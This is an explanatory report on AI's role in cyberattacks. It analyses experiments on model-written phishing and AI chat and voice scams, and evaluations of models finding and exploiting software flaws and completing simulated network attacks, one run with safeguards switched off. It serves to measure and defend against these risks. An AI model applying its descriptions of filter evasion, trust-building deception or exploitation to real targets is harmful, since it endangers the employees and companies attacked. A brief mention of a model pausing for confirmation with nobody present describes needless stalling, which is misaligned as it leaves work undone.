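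This helps explain why all the rates were so much lower in Germany. TechRadar's *Watch out — these are the phishing scams* quotes the security company Kaspersky as claiming that regular training reduces susceptibility to phishing from 60% to 5–7%. Kaspersky sells such training and its estimate of the effect is probably too high, but even a much smaller effect would produce a gap between the two groups. However, a warning should reduce clicks on human and automated emails alike, so it would help explain why the human did better only if alert readers notice the flaws in a weaker email more readily.

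The choice of model is a more direct explanation. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, including a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote the emails. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles, so they reasonably regard 10% as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

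They also regard the handwritten emails' 24.2% as an upper bound for better models, which is harder to justify. Their expert had seven minutes per email and could have done better with an hour. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a strong model could outperform the expert.

The human writers' tasks also differed between the studies. In Braunschweig, the expert wrote a separate email to each person, using the same information as the models. The American researchers wrote one well-chosen general offer for a whole group, while their model tailored each email to its recipient. Their comparison therefore does not show how well a human expert would have done with the model's profiles.

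A well-chosen topic can affect click rates more than the author does. A Greek newspaper article, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Kaspersky* (2026), reports click rates from more than 150,000 simulated phishing emails to employees in 120 countries. Emails about health and insurance had an average click rate of 28%, but one of them, about a hygiene inspection, reached 92%. The data come from customers who chose to share them, and the article doesn't give the number of recipients for each email, so the 92% may come from a small group. The spread is still a reason not to read much into the human expert result in the American experiment, which comes entirely from one email.

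Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. In the German experiment, the human writer's click rate was 14 percentage points higher than the models', and the American experiment was too small to rule out a lead of that size. It does rule out the human email drawing 2.3 times as many clicks, as in the German experiment, but that ratio was impossible because more than half of the American recipients clicked on the model's email.

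The German result is good evidence that an expert outperforms small open-weight models when the targets are staff who have been warned. The American result doesn't show whether a stronger model can match an expert. To find out, researchers would have to give a leading model and several human writers the same profiles, then send the emails to groups of a few hundred similar people. None of the experiments above did this. The models in the two main experiments also date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show what the models of late 2026 would achieve.

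### Where the 54% in industry reports comes from

Security companies often present 54% as the general success rate of AI phishing. Adaptive Security, which sells phishing simulations, puts the number in the headline of *AI Phishing vs. Traditional Phishing* (2026) and contrasts it with 12% for traditional campaigns. Both numbers match the results of the 101-person experiment, which is very probably their source.

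In that experiment, the 54% click rate came from 14 clicks among 26 volunteers, and the 12% from three clicks on one adapted spam message. Neither is an average across real campaigns. The comparison also omits the human expert's email, which made a good general offer and had a 54% click rate too. Without that result, a reader would credit the whole difference to AI.

For a company that trains its staff, the German click rate of 10% is probably a better starting point than 54%. If all thirty employees of the furniture maker received a personalised email, about three would click at the 10% rate and about 16 at the 54% rate. The attacker may need only one click, and if each employee decided independently, the chance of getting at least one would be about 96% at a click rate of 10% and still about 70% at the 3.9% that generic phishing achieved in Braunschweig. Personalisation therefore adds less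 for an attacker who can email the whole company than for one who needs a particular person, such as the bookkeeper, to click.

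## From a click to a compromised account

The bookkeeper's click took her to a fake page but did not yet give the attacker her account. Before the click, the email had to get past the company's mail filter. Afterwards, she had to enter her password, and the attacker had to get past any second login check, such as a code on her phone. The attacker then had to use the account before somebody noticed and locked it.

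### The chance of success as a product of rates

The chance that one email gives the attacker a usable account is the product of five rates:

P = d × c × s × f × u

Here d is the share of emails that reach the inbox, c is the share of delivered emails that get a click, and s is the share of clickers who enter their password. f is the share of those passwords that get the attacker past the second login check, and u is the share of opened accounts that the attacker can use before losing access.

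Every number in the following example is invented.

| Rate | Plain email | Better-written email | Better-written email, stronger login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the inbox (d) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Recipient clicks (c) | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Clicker enters password (s) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Attacker passes the second check (f) | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Attacker uses the account in time (u) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
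| Chance of success (P) | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Accounts per 10,000 emails | 8 | 20 | 1 |

The better-written email multiplies the click rate, and so the number of compromised accounts, by 2.5. The stronger login then cuts that number by a factor of 20, however good the email is. In practice, better writing may also help a little with other steps. A filter may be less likely to block the email, and someone who believes it is more likely to trust the page it links to. Better writing may also give the attacker more time, since participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues were less inclined to report the most tailored emails.

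The formula describes a single email. In a mass mailing, the outcomes affect each other, because one employee's report can lead security staff to delete the message from every inbox.

Phishing experiments usually measure only the first few steps toward a compromised account. In a university experiment described in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany and colleagues also measured how many people entered data after clicking. Of 684 people sent model-written emails, 452 opened them, 87 clicked and 35 entered data, or about 40% of those who clicked.

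The economic model by Heiding and colleagues reduces everything after the click to one assumption, that 2.35% of clicks earn the attacker money. They also tried 0.6% and 7.9%, the lowest and highest rates for any industry in their marketing data. In the model, an attacker who builds the software and values time at the global average wage breaks even at about 2,800 targets with the highest rate and about 45,900 with the lowest. The break-even point therefore varies by a factor of 16, while the click rates in their experiment differed by a factor of less than five. The profitability of automated phishing depends heavily on the steps after the click, which nobody has measured well.

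### Getting past the mail filter

Researchers at Teesside University sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 to accounts at three large email providers. Gmail let 86% of them through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%. But Yahoo also flagged 58–66% of the legitimate emails that the researchers had generated with AI. With only 63 phishing emails, the test gives only a rough idea of how these providers filter millions of messages.

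Conventional filters work partly by comparing new emails with known phishing, which is less effective when a model writes a different text for each recipient. *PiMRef* (2025), a paper on spear-phishing detection, reports that emails written by a model from a profile of the victim could escape almost all the detectors in its tests.

A language model can also filter phishing emails. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how suspicious each one was. They counted a score above 50% as a detection.

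| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, for the study's volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Model-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 2–50%, depending on the author model |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing from online databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude detected 97.25% of the phishing emails. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. GPT-4o missed most of the model-written emails, including most of those it had written itself. Knowing that a filter uses a language model is therefore not enough to predict how well it works.

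Claude produced no false positives (legitimate emails flagged as phishing), but it was tested on only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate mail would still make no mistakes on 18 such emails about 15% of the time. Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails a day, of which 10 are phishing. A filter with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10 legitimate emails a day. At 10%, it would flag 99, and staff would probably start to ignore the warnings. The researchers acknowledge that their collection is too unbalanced to show how the models would perform as general email filters.

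The 100% for model-written emails probably also overstates how well Claude would do against a real attacker. Claude often cited the sender's address when explaining its scores, and that address would be genuine if the attacker wrote from a hijacked mailbox.

In a smaller test with 20 emails and five models, detection improved when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious instead of asking its purpose. They write in their introduction that this did not increase false positives, but they report in their results that Mistral's model then flagged many legitimate emails. Cost is less of an obstacle, since they estimate that screening 1,000 emails costs $3 to $9.

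### Training and stronger logins

Companies train their staff in the hope that fewer will click on phishing emails and more will report them. Human involvement, such as clicking on a phishing email or visiting a malicious website, appeared in 60% of breaches, according to the internet intelligence company DomainTools (2025) in its summary of that year's *Data Breach Investigations Report* from the US telecommunications company Verizon. Even if training prevents few clicks, more reporting would be useful, because one employee's report can protect colleagues who have already clicked.

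*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had fallen for earlier phishing campaigns were two to three times more susceptible to model-written phishing, even after awareness training. This is weak evidence against training, because these people were probably more susceptible to begin with. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to compare them with similar untrained people.

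Heiding and colleagues expect training to offer too little protection against AI-written attacks. They point to older research on low engagement, infrequent sessions and material that soon goes out of date. A company that accepts some employees will always click can instead make the click less useful to an attacker.

Some second login factors, which are checks in addition to the password, protect an account better than others. If the factor is a code, someone fooled by a fake login page may type it in along with the password. If the factor is a button on the owner's phone that approves a login, an attacker who has the password can trigger repeated requests until the owner approves one.

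A passkey replaces the password with a secret cryptographic key stored on the user's device or in a password manager. At login, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the key, and the website checks the signature. The device ties each key to the web address where the user created it, so it will not sign anything for an imitation site at a different address, even if the user believes the site is real. The user also has no password or code to give away.

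The last column of the invented example shows this kind of login. But a passkey protects only the login. The attacker may use a weaker login method that the company still allows as a backup, or may infect the bookkeeper's computer and take over a session she has already opened. The attacker can also ask her to pay a false invoice without breaking into her account.

### How much malicious email models write

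Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda have made the most careful estimate of how much spam and malicious email language models generate. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) summarises their analysis of emails from February 2022 to April 2025. By April 2025, models were generating 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money. Spam also includes unwanted advertising, so the 51% is not the share for phishing.

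Nobody can tell from an email with certainty who or what wrote it. The researchers therefore assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any of those older emails that a detector attributed to a model had to be a false positive, which gave them an error rate. With such a rate, one can correct a raw count:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

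Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector flags 20% of this month's emails, and that it wrongly flags 2% of human-written emails and catches 80% of model-written ones. The true share of model-written emails is then (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 23%. The researchers took a more cautious approach, running three detectors, basing their estimate on the most precise one and presenting the result as a minimum.

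One weakness is that the false positive rate comes from 2022. If people have since picked up phrases typical of models, the detector will flag more human texts and the estimate will be too high. A writer who edits a model's text may escape detection, which lowers the estimate. The method also cannot distinguish an email that a model composed from a human draft that a model corrected.

The problem will probably get worse. *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting*, by the email security company Sublime Security, cites a mathematical result by Sadasivan and colleagues (2024) that the best possible detector gets closer to guessing as model-written text becomes more like human text. This seriously limits detection in a single email. An estimate for a large collection can tolerate many individual mistakes as long as the error rates are known. But as the detection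 rate approaches the false positive rate, the denominator in the formula approaches zero, and a small error in either rate can completely change the estimate.

Other estimates differ widely. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey of research, puts the share of phishing attacks that incorporated AI between September 2024 and February 2025 at 82.6%. The training company Hoxhunt found less than 5% for most of 2025, then a fourteenfold increase in the last months of the year, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026). The figures cover different collections of email, and an attack can "incorporate" AI even if a model didn't write the message. They are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much phishing is written by models today, although Hoxhunt and the Barracuda study both found growth.

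In the Barracuda study, model-written emails were more formal and contained fewer mistakes than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording worked best. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead author, Hao, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails and have not changed their strategies. Barracuda expects the better language to help emails get past filters, but the study cannot test this because it analysed only emails that Barracuda had already detected.

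### Deception by conversation and by phone

Some frauds need no fake login page because the attacker builds trust over a long conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer poses as a friend or partner for weeks before steering the victim towards a fraudulent investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could build that trust.

In one study, researchers told volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, but one was actually an agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent kept daily summaries, waited before replying, added typos and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. Both the agent and the human partner followed a plan based on real scams but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

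Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They reported more trust in the model than in the human partner (p = 0.007; a difference at least this large would be very unlikely if they trusted both equally). The model's request got 46% compliance, compared with 18% for the human's. Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the model. Several described it as an attentive listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

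The compliance result is less certain than the trust result. The percentages correspond to about ten and four people. Everyone received both requests, so the p-value from a standard test for paired answers could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both. The requests also differed, since the model recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app.

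The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better. The volunteers had signed up for a study of online relationships, so they had less reason to be suspicious than someone messaged by a stranger. Installing a harmless app for a study partner is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. The experiment is good evidence that a model can gain trust over a week of friendly conversation, but weak evidence about how many people it could defraud.

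Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or built trust with them, work that mostly consists of sending scripted text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. None reported that a model ran the trust-building stage or a whole scam alone. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, and bosses gave the final demand for money to their most skilled people.

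Mail filters don't screen these conversations. The researchers also ran the dialogues through three widely used moderation tools, which flagged none of them. Each message on its own was friendly and harmless.

Models can also hold such conversations by phone. Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system from publicly available AI tools that made voice calls and asked for sensitive information. It persuaded many of their 240 participants to disclose some of it, including people the researchers had explicitly warned about this kind of fraud. Phone calls also help attackers because the caller can answer objections as they come up.

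Data from companies suggest that phishing by phone or text message works somewhat better than phishing by email, although they do not isolate the effect of AI. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) quotes Verizon's median click rates, which were 2% in simulations by phone or text message and 1.4% in simulations by email. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that success in mobile social engineering is "up 40%", which refers to this difference between channels rather than to growth over time. Verizon had trouble finding companies that run phone simulations, so the 2% may not be typical.

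### Whether losses have risen

Verizon's 2025 report, which covers more than 22,000 security incidents, found that the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable while the amount of AI-generated text in malicious emails doubled within a year, according to CIO Dive. This is evidence against a large effect of model-written emails on breaches up to then. It does not prove that the emails were no more persuasive, because better filters or logins could have cancelled out an advantage for attackers.

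More recent figures are higher but harder to interpret. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that AI-driven attacks rose by 56% worldwide in a year and that these breaches cost $6 million on average. The figures rely on what organisations reported about their own attackers and cover all uses of AI, not just email. In the UK, where 22% of organisations reported AI-generated attacks, the average cost of a breach fell.

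The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* records an 88% increase in attempts to obtain bank transfers through business email compromise. The average sum demanded rose 45% to $61,732. These figures cover attempts, so they do not measure victims' losses, and the group does not attribute the increase to AI.

None of these sources shows that model-written email has increased losses. To show this, researchers would need to know whether a person or a model wrote the emails in many attacks and how much each attack cost, then compare attacks on similarly protected organisations. Records of losses rarely include the email that started the attack, and many victims never find out how the attacker got in.

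## Single technical tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws

With the bookkeeper's account, the attacker is inside the furniture maker's systems but can still do very little. Getting further takes technical work, such as finding a flaw in the server's software and writing code that exploits it. In 2023 OpenAI judged GPT-4 no better than existing tools at this kind of work. Since then, researchers have mostly tested models on isolated tasks, each covering one small piece of the work. By spring 2026 the best models solved so many of these tasks that their scores on some tests barely differed.

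### What the tasks involve

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. Software companies often publish only the compiled version. Reverse engineering means studying those instructions to work out what a program does, for example how it checks a licence key.

Web exploitation means attacking a website or the server behind it. For example, if a furniture maker's website lets customers look up their orders but doesn't check who is asking, a visitor can read other people's orders. Worse flaws let a visitor run commands on the server.

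Nobody can break good encryption by trying every key, so cryptography tasks contain a mistake, such as a key picked from a small range of numbers. The solver has to recognise the mistake and do the mathematics to recover the hidden text.

Other tasks involve finding a flaw or turning it into a working exploit. For example, a program might reserve memory for a 50-letter name but not check the name's length. Someone who notices the missing check has found a vulnerability. A longer name will overwrite whatever is next to it in memory, which often just makes the program crash. An exploit has to overwrite that memory with exactly the data that makes the program do what the attacker wants. Some tests count a crash as success, although a crash alone doesn't give the attacker control of the machine.

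### How researchers build and score a task

In a typical capture-the-flag task, researchers put the flag where only someone who exploits a flaw in the system can read it. They give the agent a short description, some tools and a token budget.

The flaws in these puzzles are invented and may be tidier than real ones. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service found them by feeding the programs huge numbers of random inputs, and the projects' programmers have since repaired them. The agent gets the unrepaired source code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw.

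The researchers run the agent's input on both the old and the repaired version of the program, with built-in checks that force a crash when the program misuses memory. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't. An input that crashes both has probably triggered a different flaw. The projects have a median of about 387,000 lines of code, and the median repair changed seven lines.

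In one successful attempt, the agent searched the code for the function named in the description and found a sample file of the right type among the project's tests. It made an altered version, but the program didn't crash. It then changed the file slightly, and the program crashed.

### What changes with repeated attempts

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers use "pass@1" for the success rate of a single attempt and "pass@k" for the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a certain task and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

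pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance on one attempt | At least once in 5 | At least once in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The formula applies to one task at a time, so a model's average over many tasks isn't enough to calculate its pass@k. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves every task half the time also averages 50%, but it scores 97% with five attempts.

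Counting the tasks a model completes at least once can give a very different impression of its test results than averaging its success rate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that this OpenAI model succeeded at least once in nine of ten long attack scenarios, but its average success rate on them was 59%.

Which score matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker can search a downloaded copy of a program for flaws 30 times without anyone knowing, but attacking the furniture maker's server directly may set off an alarm on the second attempt. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy if the program crashes but harder if the model merely labels a piece of code unsafe.

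When a model often fails at a task, the failed attempts raise the cost of each success. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, the average attempt cost about $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a task that a model solves 5% of the time costs about $200 per success. A larger token budget per attempt can lower this cost by turning failures into successes, but beyond some point the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

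An attacker can also try several models. Wang and colleagues tested eleven. The best solved 17.9% of the tasks, and together they solved 27.2%. Four different scaffolds, all running GPT-4.1, together solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best of them alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaffolds have complementary strengths. However, four attempts with one scaffold would probably also have solved more tasks than a single attempt, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from using different scaffolds.

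### AISI's suite of single tasks

AISI has one of the longest records of results on such tasks, from a collection it calls its "narrow" suite. The suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides those 70 tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would need to complete them.

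| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In late 2023, the models AISI tested succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 the best models averaged 50%. No model solved an expert-level task before April 2025.

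A year later, the best models solved most of them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI measured average success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The slightly older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

These figures are too imprecise to rank the top two models. All four rates match whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts, which would fit five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If that is how AISI tested them, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview. In its April post, AISI reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. Both models lead GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 by enough that chance is a less likely explanation.

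Part of the jump from 50% at apprentice level to about 70% at expert level may come from larger token budgets rather than better models. In the April post, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a practitioner or expert task, but only 2.5 million for easier tasks.

Even with the lower limit, parts of the suite are becoming too easy. Six tasks would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. In the spring, both models had still failed about 30% of attempts at expert tasks, so the tasks that take people longest are not necessarily the ones models fail most often.

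Open-weight models are several months behind closed models. In AISI's July comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the 70 tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched the older Opus 4.5 and cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices, so real costs may differ, but differences this large make repeated attempts much more affordable with open-weight models.

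More recently, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 isolated challenges. The average success rate rose from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks. The models scored 51% and 52% at evading detection. These challenges can't measure further progress in the first two areas, but there are too few of them for a score of 100% to show that the model can exploit every flaw.

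### Cybench and CyberGym

*Cybench* (2024), a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, became a standard test among AI developers. AI World reports that the hardest tasks took teams of human experts nearly 25 hours, and that the scores of Anthropic's models rose from about 17% to 100%.

*Section 3*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, gives single-attempt Cybench scores of 89% for Opus 4.5 and 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic used only 35 of the benchmark's 40 tasks because of technical constraints. AI World agrees that Mythos Preview solved every task on its first attempt, but reports that Opus 4.6's 100% counts success within 30 attempts. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about its best models, so a high score in late 2026 is weak evidence of how a new model compares with them.

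CyberGym stayed difficult for longer, but models have improved quickly on it too. The best result in the 2025 paper was 22.0%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. On all 1,507 tasks, single-attempt scores were 51% for Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview, according to a page on *CyberGym* in the same online notes.

*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, describes failures caused by the test itself, such as a flaw description that didn't match the repair. It argues that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills.

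Another problem is that a model may have read about a flaw during training. Wang and colleagues compared success rates on flaws that became public before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference for any of four models. But the groups of later flaws were small, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones. The test is also hard to repeat for newer models, because their training data probably extends past April 2025, when the latest flaw in CyberGym became public.

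In CyberGym's main test, the agent is given a description of the flaw and only has to trigger a crash. Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks built from 920 real flaws, and the agent must find the flaw, prove that it exists and write a repair. This is closer to a defender's work, because an attacker would need an exploit instead of a repair.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes used it to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Because the benchmark measures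 partial progress, that average does not necessarily mean the models produced working exploits for three out of four flaws.

### Why real targets can be harder

Designers of hacking puzzles make sure that each one has a solution, so an agent can keep looking without the risk that there is nothing to find. An attacker studying a furniture maker's order page doesn't know whether it has a usable flaw, and may waste days on it when another way in would have been easier.

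A puzzle also has a clear goal and a clear place to look. CyberGym gives some idea of how much this helps. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 9.4% of tasks when it had a description of the flaw, and in 3.5% when it didn't. The second figure somewhat understates the model's ability, since finding a different flaw didn't count, and the agents did find some previously unknown ones. Newer models may also depend less on the description.

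A wrong answer to a puzzle usually has no consequences. But if a model reports 50 flaws in real software and only two exist, somebody has to check the other 48. A success rate on known flaws doesn't count these false alarms, so depthfirst wants benchmarks to measure them as well.

Most puzzles also lack an opponent. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evasion, which suggests that avoiding detection is still harder for it than finding a flaw. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in contests where they had to attack their opponents' systems while protecting their own. The agents succeeded in 20–40% of cases, compared with about 70% on questions about security knowledge. The gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of an opponent, because many of the knowledge questions were multiple-choice and a model can get some right by guessing.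 The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Why tests can underestimate a model

A model may fail a task because the researchers stopped it too early. AISI and Irregular found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

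AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take to do it, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models lose more of their potential score.

An agent can use its tokens on one long attempt or several short ones. A long attempt lets it learn from its mistakes, while a fresh start helps if it is stuck on a bad idea. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, found that letting a model submit more than one answer broadly improved results. The value of longer attempts varied by benchmark. In some runs, the researchers also gave the model minimal feedback on whether an answer was correct. An attacker may get similar feedback from a crash or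 a successful login, but not from every step.

A model's success also depends on its settings and its scaffold, the software built around it. In the CyberGym experiments, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% when it could reason at length before acting. OpenAI's o4-mini did badly partly because it often stopped to ask for confirmation when there was no user to reply. At AISI, two weeks of work on a scaffold raised a leading model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that pairing a model with a suitable scaffold could improve results in their attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6.

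A determined attacker could use a larger budget and a better scaffold, so a score from a small budget and a plain scaffold is best read as a lower bound on how well the model can solve puzzles. The score could still overstate the model's success against real systems, because the puzzles have no defender and a larger budget doesn't change that. Nobody knows whether the overstatement and the understatement are of similar size.

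### From single tasks to a whole attack

A model that does well on single tasks can help an attacker who is stuck on one of them, such as writing an exploit for a company's outdated server. The attacker still has to choose the task, describe it to the model and decide what to do with the result.

A model that attacks alone has to do all of that itself, and its scores on single tasks poorly predict whether it can. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's single tasks, but in a 32-step simulated attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the simulated-attack result as weaker evidence than the single-task results because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

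The OpenAI models show a larger gap. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% or more on Irregular's isolated tasks in network attack and exploitation, but only 27% on Irregular's long scenarios, where GPT-6 Astra reached 59%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, on a simulated network with stronger security, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. The isolated tasks did little to predict this difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved most of them.

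## Why long sequences of steps break down

Models do worse on long attacks than on single tasks partly because an attack chain succeeds only if every necessary step does. A small chance of failure at each step therefore becomes a large one over the whole chain.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an attack has n steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, and the result of one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the attack is then:

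P = p^n

With one retry per step, the chance of completing each step goes from p to 1 − (1 − p)², which is the pass@k formula for two attempts. The table applies this to a 32-step attack, the length of AISI's simulated attack on a company.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 32 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 92% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 99.7% |

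In attacks of about 30 steps, a model that succeeds at 95% of steps completes about one attack in five, while a model that succeeds at 99% completes nearly three in four. A test of 20 single tasks could easily miss this difference, because the weaker model would still get a perfect score 36% of the time. Letting the weaker model retry each failed step once would raise its success rate per step above 99%, provided that it notices its failures and that the second attempt is independent of the first.

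### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The steps in a real attack differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at 31 of the steps but only 20% of the time at the last one, its average is about 96.5% per step. Applied to that average, the formula gives a 32% chance of completing the whole attack. The true figure is 15%, and no improvement on the 31 easier steps could raise it above 20%.

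Errors are also correlated. If a model fails because it doesn't know how the furniture maker's backup server works, it will probably fail again on the second attempt. If all the failures in the 95% case were of this sort, the chance of completing the attack would stay at 19% even with retries.

Correlation between different steps has the opposite effect. Suppose a model understands the network in 95% of its runs and gets every step right, but misunderstands it in the other 5% and gets every step wrong. Its success rate is 95% at each step and also 95% for the whole attack.

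The formula also treats a failed step as the end of the attempt, but an agent can keep trying or look for another route. In practice, agents often stall. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 29 minutes and 133,000 tokens on one search for passwords in the middle of an attack, without finding any. In other runs, agents made many attempts that differed only superficially and failed in the same way.

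### A constant rate of failure

Steps are hard to count, since "get into the server" could be one step or ten, so the research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Its success rate then falls with task length t in the way that a radioactive material decays, and the 50% time horizon T is its half-life:

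P(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

This is the earlier formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. The formula also implies that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% one. METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with a measured value of 15.

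Ord found that this curve fitted the results on METR's 170 tasks, some of them in cybersecurity, about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra adjustable number. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claimed only that the failure rate was roughly constant, and he left open whether the result would hold for other sets of tasks.

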